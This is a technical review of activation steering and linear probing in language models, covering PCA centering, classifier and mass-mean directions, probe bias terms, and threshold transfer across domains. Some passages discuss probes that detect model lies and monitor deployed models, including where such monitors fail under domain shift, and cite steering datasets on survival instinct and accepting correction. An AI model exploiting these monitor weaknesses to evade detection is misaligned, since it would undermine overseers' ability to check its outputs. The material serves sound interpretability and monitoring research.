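The usual remedy for unwanted features is a contrast pair, two inputs that ideally differ only in the concept under study. But *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that positive and negative prompts often also differ in length, sentence structure or answer format. Any such difference that is consistent across the pairs goes into the vector, and adding more pairs like these doesn't remove it.

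In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how an uneven mix of topics affects steering vectors. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that gives steered text a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. For each concept, they subtracted the average of all the concept averages. With a natural mix of topics, the resulting vectors scored 0.565. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the score fell to 0.306, and the vectors had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of that group. Removing that direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.583. Subtracting the average had removed the offset in every case, so the fall came from the choice of examples.

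The same study compared two references, a single set of texts without any particular concept and the average over all the concepts, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The average over concepts did better in every model, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points judging by the reported scores. That is a large gain when the simple difference in means scores below 0.5. This is plausibly because texts written to express other concepts resemble the target texts more closely than concept-free texts do, so more of the shared style cancels.

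Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use an even closer match. They let a model write an answer under an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then run the same answer through the model again without the instruction. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first, token by token, cancels the answer's topic, length and wording and leaves the effect of the instruction. In Llama-3.2-3B, this effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. A single averaged vector added equally at every token cannot reproduce that pattern.

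## Mean differences, principal components and classifiers compared

Researchers turn contrast pairs into a steering vector in several ways. Many average the differences between the positive and negative activations, which gives the difference in means. Others take the first principal component of those differences, or train a classifier to tell positive from negative activations and use its weights as the vector. These methods can give quite different directions for the same pairs, partly because standard principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average of its inputs.

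### Centering a set of differences

Let dᵢ be the positive activation of pair i minus its negative activation, and let d̄ be the average of all the dᵢ. PCA finds the direction u, of length one, along which a set of vectors varies most. Centered PCA, the standard version, measures this variation from the average of the vectors, so it maximizes the variance of u · dᵢ. Uncentered PCA measures it from zero and maximizes the average of (u · dᵢ)². The average square of any list of numbers equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

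average of (u · dᵢ)² = (u · d̄)² + variance of u · dᵢ

In matrix form, the same fact is

average of dᵢdᵢᵀ = d̄d̄ᵀ + C

Here dᵢdᵢᵀ is the outer product, a table of the products of all pairs of entries in dᵢ. C is the covariance matrix of the differences. Uncentered PCA uses the whole sum, so a large shared difference dominates the result. Centered PCA uses only C, which contains just the variation between pairs.

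Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1). The first coordinate is the concept, which changes by 4 in every pair, and the second is an incidental feature such as answer length. The average difference is (4, 0). Uncentered PCA uses the variation around zero, which is 16 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so it returns (1, 0), the direction of the concept. Centered PCA uses the variation around the average, which is 0 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so it returns (0, 1), at right angles to the concept.

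Centering the activations helped in the previous section because it removes an offset that has little to do with the concept, since an activation of zero has no special meaning for the concept. A difference of zero, however, means that the positive and negative texts produced the same activation. Centering the differences does harm because it removes the average difference, which is what the researcher wants to find.

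Uncentered PCA can still miss the concept. If the second coordinate changed by ±5 instead of ±1, its variation of 25 would exceed the concept's 16, and both versions would return (0, 1). The result depends on how closely the differences agree and how the rest of their variation is distributed. If all the differences have the same length, the shared part's fraction of their total squared length equals their average cosine similarity, by the same argument as for the mean offset. An average cosine of 0.2 can be enough for PCA to find the shared difference if the other 0.8 is spread evenly over 100 directions, since each then accounts for only 0.008. It is too small if the 0.8 is split equally between two directions, which then account for 0.4 each.

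### Flipped signs and pair midpoints

Multiplying about half of the differences by −1 makes centered PCA safe to use. The shared difference then nearly cancels out of the average, so centering removes almost nothing. The flips don't affect uncentered PCA, because the outer product of a vector with itself stays the same when the vector changes sign. Centered and uncentered PCA therefore give nearly the same answer.

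With random signs and N pairs, centering removes on average 1/N of the matrix, or 2% for 50 pairs. Small sets are riskier because all the signs can come out the same, which happens one time in 16 with five pairs. Centering then removes the whole shared difference, as it would if no signs had been flipped. Alternating plus and minus signs avoids this.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied PCA to differences between activations. For behaviors such as lying, the researchers took the difference between a model's activations under a prompt that asked for the behavior and under a reference prompt, then multiplied the i-th difference by (−1)ⁱ before applying PCA. For concepts such as truthfulness, they took differences between texts without using labels, so the concept is sometimes stronger in the first text and sometimes in the second, which has much the same effect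 as flipping signs. If the texts were paired at random, the result would be close to ordinary PCA on the activations, because the average outer product of the difference between two random activations with itself is twice the activations' covariance. Zou and colleagues found that pairing gave better results when the two texts were alike except for the target.

The published recipe therefore keeps the shared difference, but the code that implements it does so only if the differences have mixed signs. In *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), adapted from Zou and colleagues' repository, the PCA routine subtracts the mean of its input vectors before finding the components. If the inputs are all positive-minus-negative differences, this step removes the shared difference without any warning.

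EasySteer, software for steering language models (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), includes a related method that centers each pair on its own midpoint. It subtracts the average of a pair's two activations from each of them, which leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, and applies PCA to all the resulting vectors together. These vectors average zero, so centering them again changes nothing, and the result is the same as uncentered PCA on the differences. EasySteer also offers PCA directly on the differences, where centering can matter. The table applies each procedure to the four pairs from the example.

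| Vectors given to PCA | Variation along the concept | Variation along the incidental coordinate | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, uncentered | 16 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Differences, centered | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Differences with alternating signs, centered | 16 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Activations minus pair midpoints | 4 | 0.25 | (1, 0) |

PCA doesn't determine whether the direction is u or −u, since both describe the same line. Xu and colleagues choose the sign that gives positive examples the higher average score, a step that the difference in means doesn't need.

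### What the squared-error theorem proves

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical argument for the difference in means. They ask which vector v, added to every negative activation, brings it closest to its positive partner. The error is the average of ‖dᵢ − v‖², which splits into two parts:

average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

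Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v equals d̄, so the difference in means is the best choice. In the four-pair example, its error is 1, while the vector (0, 1) from centered PCA has an error of 18.

The theorem is correct, but it holds for any list of vectors, because an average always minimizes the squared distance to the items averaged. It would hold even if the texts were labeled "positive" and "negative" by coin toss. Changing which positive text is paired with which negative text also leaves d̄ unchanged. The proof doesn't involve the rest of the network, so it doesn't establish that a smaller distance between activations produces more of the desired behavior. Squared distance counts every direction equally, while the later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. The theorem also implies that a steering strength of 1 is best, but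 in their main experiments Im and Li chose the strength for each vector from six values between 0.5 and 3, using a separate set of questions.

### Four methods on seven behaviors

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13. Each contrast pair used the same multiple-choice question, followed once by the letter of the answer that showed a behavior and once by the letter of the answer that showed its opposite. They compared the mean difference, the first principal component of the differences, the first principal component of all the activations together, and the weights of a classifier without a bias term. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the behavior, first with the vector added and then with it subtracted. A good vector makes the first number high and the second low.

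| Behavior | Mean difference | Component of differences | Component of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69 / 14 | 47 / 24 | 47 / 35 | 42 / 21 |
| Accepting correction | 86 / 24 | 64 / 51 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 37 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65 / 32 | 51 / 41 | 51 / 41 | 54 / 37 |
| Refusal | 88 / 23 | 64 / 63 | 65 / 64 | 79 / 49 |
| Self-awareness | 65 / 14 | 36 / 33 | 36 / 33 | 40 / 18 |
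| Survival instinct | 62 / 22 | 55 / 34 | 55 / 34 | 43 / 34 |
| Wealth seeking | 64 / 28 | 54 / 44 | 54 / 44 | 56 / 36 |

The mean difference did best on every behavior, both when added and when subtracted. The average gap between adding and subtracting it was 49 percentage points, compared with 23 for the classifier, 11 for the principal component of the differences and 8 for the principal component of the activations. The two principal components had almost no effect on refusal.

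The results were more mixed when the model wrote its own answers and GPT-4 scored them on a ten-point scale. The mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviors and the classifier on three. For accepting correction, the score with the vector added differed from the score with it subtracted by 7.6 points for the classifier and 2.3 for the mean difference. Neither principal component had an effect of more than a point on any behavior.

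Im and Li also looked at multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. For all seven behaviors, adding the mean difference made that answer less likely, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier vector made it more likely, by 1 to 12 points. The theorem covers only moving negative activations to where the positive ones are, and it gives no reason to expect that pushing an activation already there will help. The mean difference still did better overall because it helped so much on the other questions.

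### Whether centering explains the poor results for PCA

Im and Li describe the principal component of the differences as the direction in which the differences vary most. They point out that it is undefined if every pair has exactly the same difference, because there is then no variation. This is true of centered PCA without sign flips. With the alternating signs that Zou and colleagues used, PCA recovers the shared direction of identical differences exactly, so this theoretical objection applies to the centering and not to PCA itself.

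The same may be true of some of the experimental results, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that the vectors had different lengths. Im and Li scaled each principal component to length one, so with a maximum strength of 3 it could move an activation by at most 3 units. The mean difference kept its natural length, which grows with the distance between the classes. The classifier vector's length was the standard deviation of the activations along it. For accepting correction, Im and Li found that the classifier vector and the mean difference had similar directions but that the classifier vector was much shorter, and they attribute its weaker results to its shorter length.

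Length can't be the whole explanation for PCA, because PCA found the wrong direction for at least one behavior, accepting correction. When Im and Li plotted the activations for that behavior along each vector, the mean difference and the classifier separated the positive examples from the negative ones, but the principal components did not.

The answer letters are another possible explanation, which Im and Li did not test. Suppose the answer that shows the behavior is A in half the questions and B in the other half. Each difference then contains the behavior plus either "A minus B" or "B minus A". If the behavior contributes 2 along one coordinate and the letters contribute 6 or −6 along another, the differences are (2, 6) and (2, −6). Their average is (2, 0) because the letters cancel. PCA squares the coordinates before averaging, so the letters don't cancel and contribute 36, compared with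 4 for the behavior. PCA therefore returns the letter direction with or without centering, and flipping signs wouldn't help.

This would also explain why the two principal components, when added, scored within half a percentage point of each other on every behavior. For any set of pairs, the covariance of all the activations is the covariance of the pair midpoints plus a quarter of the average outer product of the differences. If the letter dominates that average and the questions vary less, PCA on the activations finds the letter too. However, the scores would also be this close if both vectors were too short to have any effect.

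Finding out how much of the failure comes from centering would require comparing centered and uncentered components, scaled to the same length, on the same pairs. Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of several methods on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their results suggest that PCA can do well under other conditions.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | PCA | Classifier |
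|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.1% | 60.1% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6% | 56.8% | 62.7% | 56.7% |

PCA performed almost the same as the mean difference in one model and 6 percentage points better in the other. When the models wrote free answers, it did slightly worse in both. Xu and colleagues describe two PCA variants but don't specify which one they used here, so these results can't settle how centering affects PCA. They do show that PCA doesn't always trail the mean difference by as much as it did in Im and Li's experiment.

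Even with the signs flipped, PCA can give a poor direction on small samples. Zou and colleagues built directions for question-answering tests from a handful of examples, and a small fraction of runs did much worse than average. They attributed this to random samples in which the first component captured some superficial feature. Averaging is less prone to this problem because a feature that raises some differences and lowers others tends to cancel out.

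The methods should disagree most when the differences point in many directions, but then the mean difference may not work well either. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviors whose training differences had high cosine similarity with one another, and for those where the vector separated positive from negative activations well. When the differences agree closely, the shared part dominates the uncentered matrix, and PCA gives nearly the same direction as the average. Braun suggests that when they disagree, no single direction may represent the behavior adequately, in which case a better way of choosing one wouldn't help.

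### When a classifier gives a different direction

A classifier has a different goal from an average, because it needs a direction along which the two classes overlap as little as possible. The Fisher criterion, a standard measure of this from statistics, divides the squared gap between the class averages by the spread within the classes:

(u · d̄)² / (uᵀ(K₊ + K₋)u)

K₊ and K₋ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations, each centered on its own class average. The best direction is proportional to (K₊ + K₋)⁻¹d̄, where d̄ is the mean difference. It matches the direction of d̄ if activations within a class vary equally in every direction, or if d̄ lies along one of the principal components of that variation. Otherwise it tilts away from directions in which activations vary a lot within the classes.

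The tilt can bring in features unrelated to the concept. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation contains the concept plus the formality of the text, and the second contains formality alone. The class averages differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The Fisher direction is then (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second coordinate from the first removes most of the formality and leaves the concept. The classes are 2.3 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 1 along the mean difference.

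(1, −0.9) is clearly a better readout than (1, 0), but it is a worse steering vector in at least one respect, because adding it would also make the text less formal, even though the two classes are equally formal on average. Its cosine with the mean difference is 0.74. Multiplying the Fisher direction by the within-class covariance recovers the mean difference, which is one way to convert a readout into a displacement.

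In practice, a classifier's direction can be very close to the mean difference. The two should usually differ when the classifier is trained on plenty of data, because activations in real models vary far more in some directions than in others. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained classifiers on 50 pairs of honest and dishonest answers and 50 pairs of compassionate and dismissive ones, using models with 70 and 27 billion parameters. They report that the classifier's direction closely matched the mean difference at every layer for both traits. They also set the vector's length to the gap between the class averages along it, which avoids the problem of short classifier vectors in Im and Li's comparison.

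The small number of examples may help explain the agreement. Im and Li show that if a classifier starts with all its weights at zero and has equally many examples of each class, its first training step is exactly in the direction of the mean difference. Later steps can move the classifier's direction closer to the Fisher direction, but a penalty on large weights, which many classifiers include, keeps it nearer to the mean difference. A hundred examples also contain little information about how activations vary across thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can't reliably identify which directions are noisy. The two methods would probably differ more with more data and a weaker penalty.

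A lower cosine similarity wouldn't necessarily mean worse steering. Braun built vectors for the same behaviors from seven kinds of prompt and found that the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

The centering inside the Fisher criterion can sometimes be a disadvantage. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) steered a small model that generates particle collisions, aiming to shift the mass of one particle, the Z boson, without disturbing the rest of the output. They built their vectors from gradients, which measure how much the mass of each generated pair of muons responds to a small change in the activations. They compared the mean difference and the Fisher direction with a rule that uses the average squared response, without subtracting the mean first.

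| Rule for choosing the direction | Average change in the rest of the mass spectrum |
|---|---|
| Squared response, uncentered | 11% |
| Mean difference | 36% |
| Fisher criterion | 72% |

Urquía-Calderón and colleagues chose steering strengths that moved the Z boson about equally far in each case. The last column covers masses below 60 GeV, well away from the Z boson at 91 GeV. The Fisher criterion penalizes a direction if the other muon pairs respond to it unevenly, but centering removes any response they share, so the whole background can shift together without penalty. The mean difference has the opposite weakness, since large responses in individual pairs can cancel in the average. Measuring squared responses from zero penalizes both shared and uneven responses. Zero is the right reference point here because it means that steering leaves the muon pair unchanged.

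## Linear probes and their bias term

A linear probe scores an activation h as w · h + c. The weights w set the direction along which the probe measures, and the bias term c sets the threshold, which is how far along that direction an activation must lie to be classified as positive. Without a bias term, the weights have to set both the direction and the threshold, so they can point away from the direction that separates the classes. A researcher who takes such weights as the concept's direction then includes some of the mean offset in it.

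### How the offset tilts a probe

The boundary between yes and no is the set of activations that score zero. It is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface, or hyperplane, in more. It is perpendicular to w and lies |c|/‖w‖ from the origin, so without a bias term it passes through the origin.

Suppose activations with the concept average (2, 3) and activations without it average (2, 1). The averages differ only in the second coordinate and share an offset of 2 in the first. Weights of (0, 1) use only the second coordinate, but they give scores of 3 and 1, which are both positive, so a probe without a bias term would put both averages in the same class. A line through zero separates the averages evenly only if it passes through their midpoint, (2, 2), and the weights perpendicular to that line are (−1, 1).

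| Weights | Bias | Score of (2, 3) | Score of (2, 1) | Angle to class difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | none | 3 | 1 | 0° |
| (−1, 1) | none | 1 | −1 | 45° |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0° |

The last two probes give the same scores for the class averages but can differ on other activations. On a different kind of text, the first coordinate might be 4 instead of 2. The activation (4, 3), which has the concept, would then score −1 on the tilted probe and 1 on the probe with a bias term. The shared offset substitutes for the bias in the tilted probe, so the probe's threshold changes with the offset.

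The tilt depends on how much of the offset lies at right angles to the concept, so a longer offset can make the tilt smaller. If the class averages were (20, 3) and (20, 1), the weights (−0.1, 1) would separate them with a tilt of only 6 degrees, because a small weight on a large coordinate supplies the constant. If they were (0, 3) and (0, 1), the offset would lie entirely along the concept, and no probe without a bias term could separate them.

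The tilt can also make unrelated concepts look similar. A second concept with the same averages along a third coordinate would get the weights (−1, 0, 1). These weights have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the first concept's weights, (−1, 1, 0), although the two concepts are at right angles.

### When centering can replace the bias term

Subtracting a vector m from every activation has the same effect on the scores as a bias term of −w · m. In the example, subtracting the midpoint (2, 2) moves the class averages to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which the weights (0, 1) separate without a bias term. In practice, researchers usually subtract the average of the training data, which equals the midpoint only if both classes have the same number of examples.

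If 90% of the examples have the concept, the average is (2, 2.8), and centering puts the threshold at 2.8. Suppose activations vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The probe then misses 34% of the examples with the concept, compared with 2% for a threshold at 2. Centering moves the threshold toward the common class, but the threshold with the fewest errors is about 1.7, farther from that class, because most of the examples belong to it.

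Even a probe with a bias term can depend on centering, because some software applies the usual penalty on large weights to the bias term too. In the example, the smallest weights that give scores of 1 and −1 are (0, 1), with a bias of −2. If the penalty also includes the square of the bias, the solution with the smallest penalty has weights (−0.8, 1) and a bias of −0.4. The tilt is then 39 degrees, almost as large as with no bias term. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, report this dependence for logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, in the software library they used. The weights could change depending on which average was subtracted, while a difference in means stayed the same.

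With a very strong penalty, logistic regression approaches the difference in means if the data are balanced and centered. For a probe without a bias term, the weights in this limit are proportional to

p × (average with the concept) − (1 − p) × (average without it)

where p is the share of examples with the concept. If p is 0.5, the offset cancels. If p is 0.9 and the data are not centered, the weights are (1.6, 2.6), which tilt 32 degrees toward the offset. Centering first gives (0, 0.36), which has the right direction. Centering can therefore protect the direction from class imbalance while leaving the threshold in the wrong place.

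### Mass-mean probes

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used mass-mean probes, whose weights are a difference in means, to study how language models represent true and false statements. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used the same method to detect lies, subtracting the average activation for truthful answers from the average for deceptive ones.

The subtraction removes the offset from the weights but not from the scores. In the example, the weights (0, 2) give the class averages scores of 6 and 2, so the probe still needs a bias term. A bias of −4 puts the threshold at the midpoint. As Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, point out, the probe then assigns each activation to the class with the nearer average. This follows from the identity

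‖h − μ₋‖² − ‖h − μ₊‖² = 2(μ₊ − μ₋) · (h − midpoint)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages with and without the concept. Distances don't depend on the origin, so neither do the probe's answers. The midpoint is a good threshold if both classes are equally common and vary equally along the direction, but Sadhu and colleagues found that the second condition failed in their data.

Mass-mean probes can work better than logistic regression outside the setting where they were built. Alpman and Altun moved probes from one language model to another, using 600 neutral sentences to align the two activation spaces. Mass-mean probes had a higher AUROC than logistic regression at telling safe from unsafe prompts (0.97 against 0.91) and on a set of mathematics problems (0.78 against 0.70). They did slightly better on questions about common misconceptions and tied on a fourth task. Within a single model, however,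 Sadhu and colleagues found that logistic regression did as well or slightly better at every training set size.

### Separate normalization in contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, trains a truth probe without labels. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it works. The model reads each question twice, once with the positive answer and once with the negative one, such as "yes" and "no". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, and training minimizes the average of

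(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to one, and the second is small if one of them is close to zero. A probe that only detects the word "yes" gives probabilities of 1 and 0 on every question, which is a perfect result by this measure.

To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalized the two sets of activations separately. They subtracted the average "yes" version from each "yes" version and divided by the standard deviation, then did the same for the "no" versions. Suppose the first coordinate represents truth and the second represents the answer word. The "yes" version is (1, 5) when yes is correct and (−1, 5) when it is not, and the corresponding "no" versions are (−1, −5) and (1, −5). If yes is correct half the time, the two averages are (0, 5) and (0, −5). Subtracting each average from its own set removes the answer word and leaves the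 truth coordinate. A single average over both sets would be (0, 0), so subtracting it would remove nothing.

Centering the differences of contrast pairs was harmful in the previous section because every difference contained the target concept with the same sign. Here the shared part is the answer word, while the truth changes sign from question to question. If "yes" were correct for every question, the average "yes" activation would be (1, 5), and subtracting it would remove the truth along with the answer word.

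The normalization removes only what all the questions have in common. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues showed that distracting text could interfere with the method. For instance, when they added one random word to half the prompts and a different one to the rest, the resulting probes often detected the random word instead of the truth. This is surprising because both versions of a question contain the same word, so it should cancel. Laurito and colleagues suggest that it doesn't because models also represent combinations of features, such as the answer "yes" together with the word "banana".

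Suppose the difference between the "yes" and "no" versions of a prompt has one coordinate for truth, one for the answer word, and one for the combination of the answer word and a random word. The difference is (±2, 10, 6) for prompts with the random word "banana" and (±2, 10, −6) for prompts with "shed". Subtracting the average over all prompts, (0, 10, 0), leaves ±2 for truth and ±6 for the combination, so the most prominent remaining difference is now due to the random word.

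Laurito and colleagues' repair, cluster normalization, has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair, which cancels the answer and its truth but keeps the distracting word.
2. Group similar pair averages with a clustering algorithm.
3. Normalize the "yes" and "no" versions separately within each group.

In the toy example, the group averages are (0, 10, 6) and (0, 10, −6), so subtracting each from its own group leaves only truth. Laurito and colleagues tested the repair on film reviews with the language model Mistral-7B. They also applied it to a simpler method that uses the top principal component of the normalized differences.

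| Distraction | Method | Accuracy, one normalization for all prompts | Accuracy, cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% |
| Random word | Principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Opinion of a fictional expert | Contrast-consistent search | 56% | 77% |
| Opinion of a fictional expert | Principal component | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with the opinion, so the repair closed only part of the gap. In a third experiment, where the prompts presented the answers as those of a careful professor, the repair changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The method also relies on pair averages containing no information about truth. If the clusters separated questions where yes is correct from the others, the subtraction would remove that information too.

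Later results also suggest that contrast-consistent search isn't as independent of labels as it appears. When Sadhu and colleagues applied it to texts that follow or break a regulation, its AUROC was 0.917 when they used labels to choose the layer, but 0.69 when they relied on the method alone to choose it. Random directions averaged 0.71 with layers chosen using labels.

### Directions transfer better than thresholds

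If a new dataset shifts every activation by the same vector, a probe still ranks the examples in the same order, but its fixed threshold may misclassify some of them. A probe can therefore fail on new data even though its direction still separates the classes.

Sadhu and colleagues measured the two effects separately with mass-mean probes on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They used cases from 20 domains, such as data protection, finance and health privacy, fitted a probe on each domain, and tested it on all the others.

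| Measure | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy with the midpoint threshold | 90.3% | 88.0% on average, 55.6% in the worst tail |
| False alarms with a threshold set to allow 5% | 5% | 7% at the median, 26–31% at the 95th percentile |

The direction lost almost nothing, and even the worst pair of domains had an AUROC of at least 0.79. The threshold was usually adequate too, but in the worst cases it was little better than guessing, so the average of 88% is not very reassuring for someone who relies on a detector in one particular domain.

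These domains may be an easy test for the direction. The texts share a format, and deleting the regulation from them barely changed the AUROC, so the probe probably responds to whether a scenario sounds like a violation of some kind. When Sadhu and colleagues pooled data from several benchmarks and tested on a held-out one, the average AUROC was only 0.728. Directions from compliance data were close to useless on general safety data, and on average the reverse also held.

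*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar pattern when moving probes between styles of writing. Six probes learned to distinguish moral from neutral content in short statements, each for one theme, such as care or authority. On stories about moral dilemmas, the authority and loyalty probes performed near chance with their original thresholds. But the moral text scored higher than its matched neutral text in over 90% of pairs on average.

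Reblitz-Richardson attributes the failure to the thresholds rather than the directions. However, the pair test is less strict than AUROC because it cancels anything the two texts share. If three moral texts score 10, 5 and 1 and their neutral partners score 9, 4 and 0, pair accuracy is 100%, but no threshold classifies more than four of the six texts correctly, and the AUROC is 0.67. High pair accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a new threshold would fix the classifier.

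*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tests this more directly by keeping a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions and choosing a new threshold on labelled examples from each new dataset. The new thresholds improved results by 2.7 to 23.7%, and performance was on average only 2.6% lower than with directions built from the new datasets.

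Moustafa and colleagues' experiments on lie detection include both kinds of failure. At an early layer of a model with 24 billion parameters, their mass-mean probe had an AUROC of 0.62 on each of two sets of lies, but its fixed threshold caught 97% of the lies in one set and none in the other. On a third set, in which models denied knowing how to do something dangerous, five types of probe had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. These probes usually ranked lies below honest answers, so no threshold could have fixed them.

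A new setting can also rotate the direction by a smaller amount. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between true and false completions with and without background text in the prompt. In four models, the two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and much more similar in the middle layers, though never identical. Subtracting the average of the new data can correct for a shift but not for a rotation.

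### Recentering on new data

The simplest correction for a shift is to subtract the new dataset's average from its activations, instead of the training data's average. This needs no labels. Suppose the new data raise the second coordinate by 1.5, so the class averages are (2, 4.5) and (2, 2.5). With the old threshold of 2, the probe would label nearly everything as having the concept. If the classes are balanced, the new average is (2, 3.5), and recentering puts the threshold at 3.5, halfway between the two class averages.

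Recentering assumes that the shift is unrelated to the concept and that the mix of classes has stayed the same. The second assumption often fails when a probe monitors a deployed model, because bad behavior is usually rare. If only 5% of the new examples have the concept, their average is (2, 2.6), and with the same spread as before, 42% of the examples without the concept would trigger a false alarm. If every new example has the concept, recentering treats the concept as part of the shift, and the probe labels half the examples as lacking it.

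If examples without the concept are easy to collect, setting the threshold from them alone is safer. In this case, a threshold of 3.32 gives false alarms on 5% of them and still catches 99% of examples with the concept. Alpman and Altun recommend this approach, provided that the harmless examples come from the setting where the probe will run. A threshold based on harmless prompts from a different dataset produced too many false alarms.

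Recentering also doesn't correct differences in scale. If scores vary twice as much in the new data, a threshold at the midpoint still works, but a threshold that gave 5% false alarms before would now give more. Dividing by the new standard deviation corrects this, but it also assumes that the classes differ by the same number of standard deviations as before.

Centering can change the ranking of examples if the probe's inputs are cosines instead of raw activations. Alpman and Altun tested a method that describes each text by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of sentences. On a new set of prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model, the AUROC was 0.43 without centering and 0.61 with it. Centering helped on five of seven tasks and slightly hurt on the other two.

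Another approach gives every example its own reference point. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) ask a model whether it answered truthfully, insert the reply "Yes." and record the probe's score, then do the same with "No." and take the difference. Any constant that the conversation adds to both scores cancels, so the method needs no average over new data. For a linear probe, the result depends on the displacement between two activations instead of on a single activation.

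### Why probe weights may not be good steering vectors

Steering with a probe's weights moves activations along a direction meant for reading the concept, which can change more than the concept. In the tilted example, adding the weights (−1, 1) to the average without the concept, (2, 1), gives (1, 2). This raises the probe's score from −1 to 1, the same score as for the average with the concept, (2, 3). But it also lowers the first coordinate, which is 2 in both averages. Adding the class difference (0, 2) instead gives (2, 3).

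In 2014 Haufe and colleagues warned researchers in brain imaging about the same confusion. Large weights on a sensor don't necessarily mean that the sensor contains the signal, because a classifier may use it only to cancel noise elsewhere. Their solution was to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how the measurements change as the score rises. For a single linear probe, the conversion is

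pattern = Cov(h) w / variance of w · h

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose that half the activations are exactly (2, 3) and the other half exactly (2, 1). The first coordinate never varies, so the tilted weights (−1, 1) give the pattern (0, 1), which points along the class difference. If the activations also vary within each class by a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, the pattern has a tilt of 11 degrees, compared with 45 for the weights. Using the class labels in place of the scores removes the remaining tilt and gives the difference in means.

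A linear probe can predict a concept well even when the concept explains little of the variation in the activations. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) predicted known factors from activations, and activations from the factors. In a simulation with two factors, the factors could be predicted almost perfectly from the activations of a wide network with random weights, but they explained only about 20% of the variation in those activations. In a network trained with a strong penalty on its weights, they explained 99%. Predicting activations from a factor estimates how activations change with that factor, which is closer to what steering requires, but Kutluozen and colleagues did not test steering.

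In language models, the gap between probe weights and mean differences can be large. Reblitz-Richardson found average cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 between them (angles of 44 to 48 degrees). The probes had a bias term, so a missing one can't explain the gap. Each probe learned from only 32 pairs of texts, so the gap isn't simply a result of plentiful data either. The training method may have contributed, because it used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. This can turn the weights away from the mean difference as early as the first step.

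Probe weights can still work for steering. Adding them always raises the probe's own score, so a higher score at the same layer is not evidence that they affect the model. *Stories in Space* (2026) used a somewhat better test, adding probe weights for happiness at layers 7 to 14 and finding that the effect lasted to the output layer. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that adding the moral directions changed the text a model wrote, but the largest changes came at unusually high strengths, and the experiment did not include random directions for comparison.

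## Erasing a concept or setting it to a chosen level

Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, so an activation that already contains a lot of a concept ends up with even more. Removing the concept or setting it to a chosen level requires replacing the amount already there. A projection does this by setting the activation's position along the concept's direction to a constant, usually zero. Zero may be a rare value in the network's normal operation.

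### One push and two projections

Suppose activations without a concept average (5, 2) and activations with it average (5, 6), so the difference in means is (0, 4). The table shows three ways to edit the activation (4, 5).

| Edit | Result for (4, 5) | Class means afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add the class difference | (4, 9) | (5, 6) and (5, 10) |
| Project to zero | (4, 0) | (5, 0) for both |
| Project to the lower class mean | (4, 2) | (5, 2) for both |

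Adding the class difference moves both class means by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 4 and a linear probe only needs a new threshold. Each projection sets the second coordinate of every activation to a constant, so that coordinate no longer contains any information. The two projections remove the same information and differ only in the constant.

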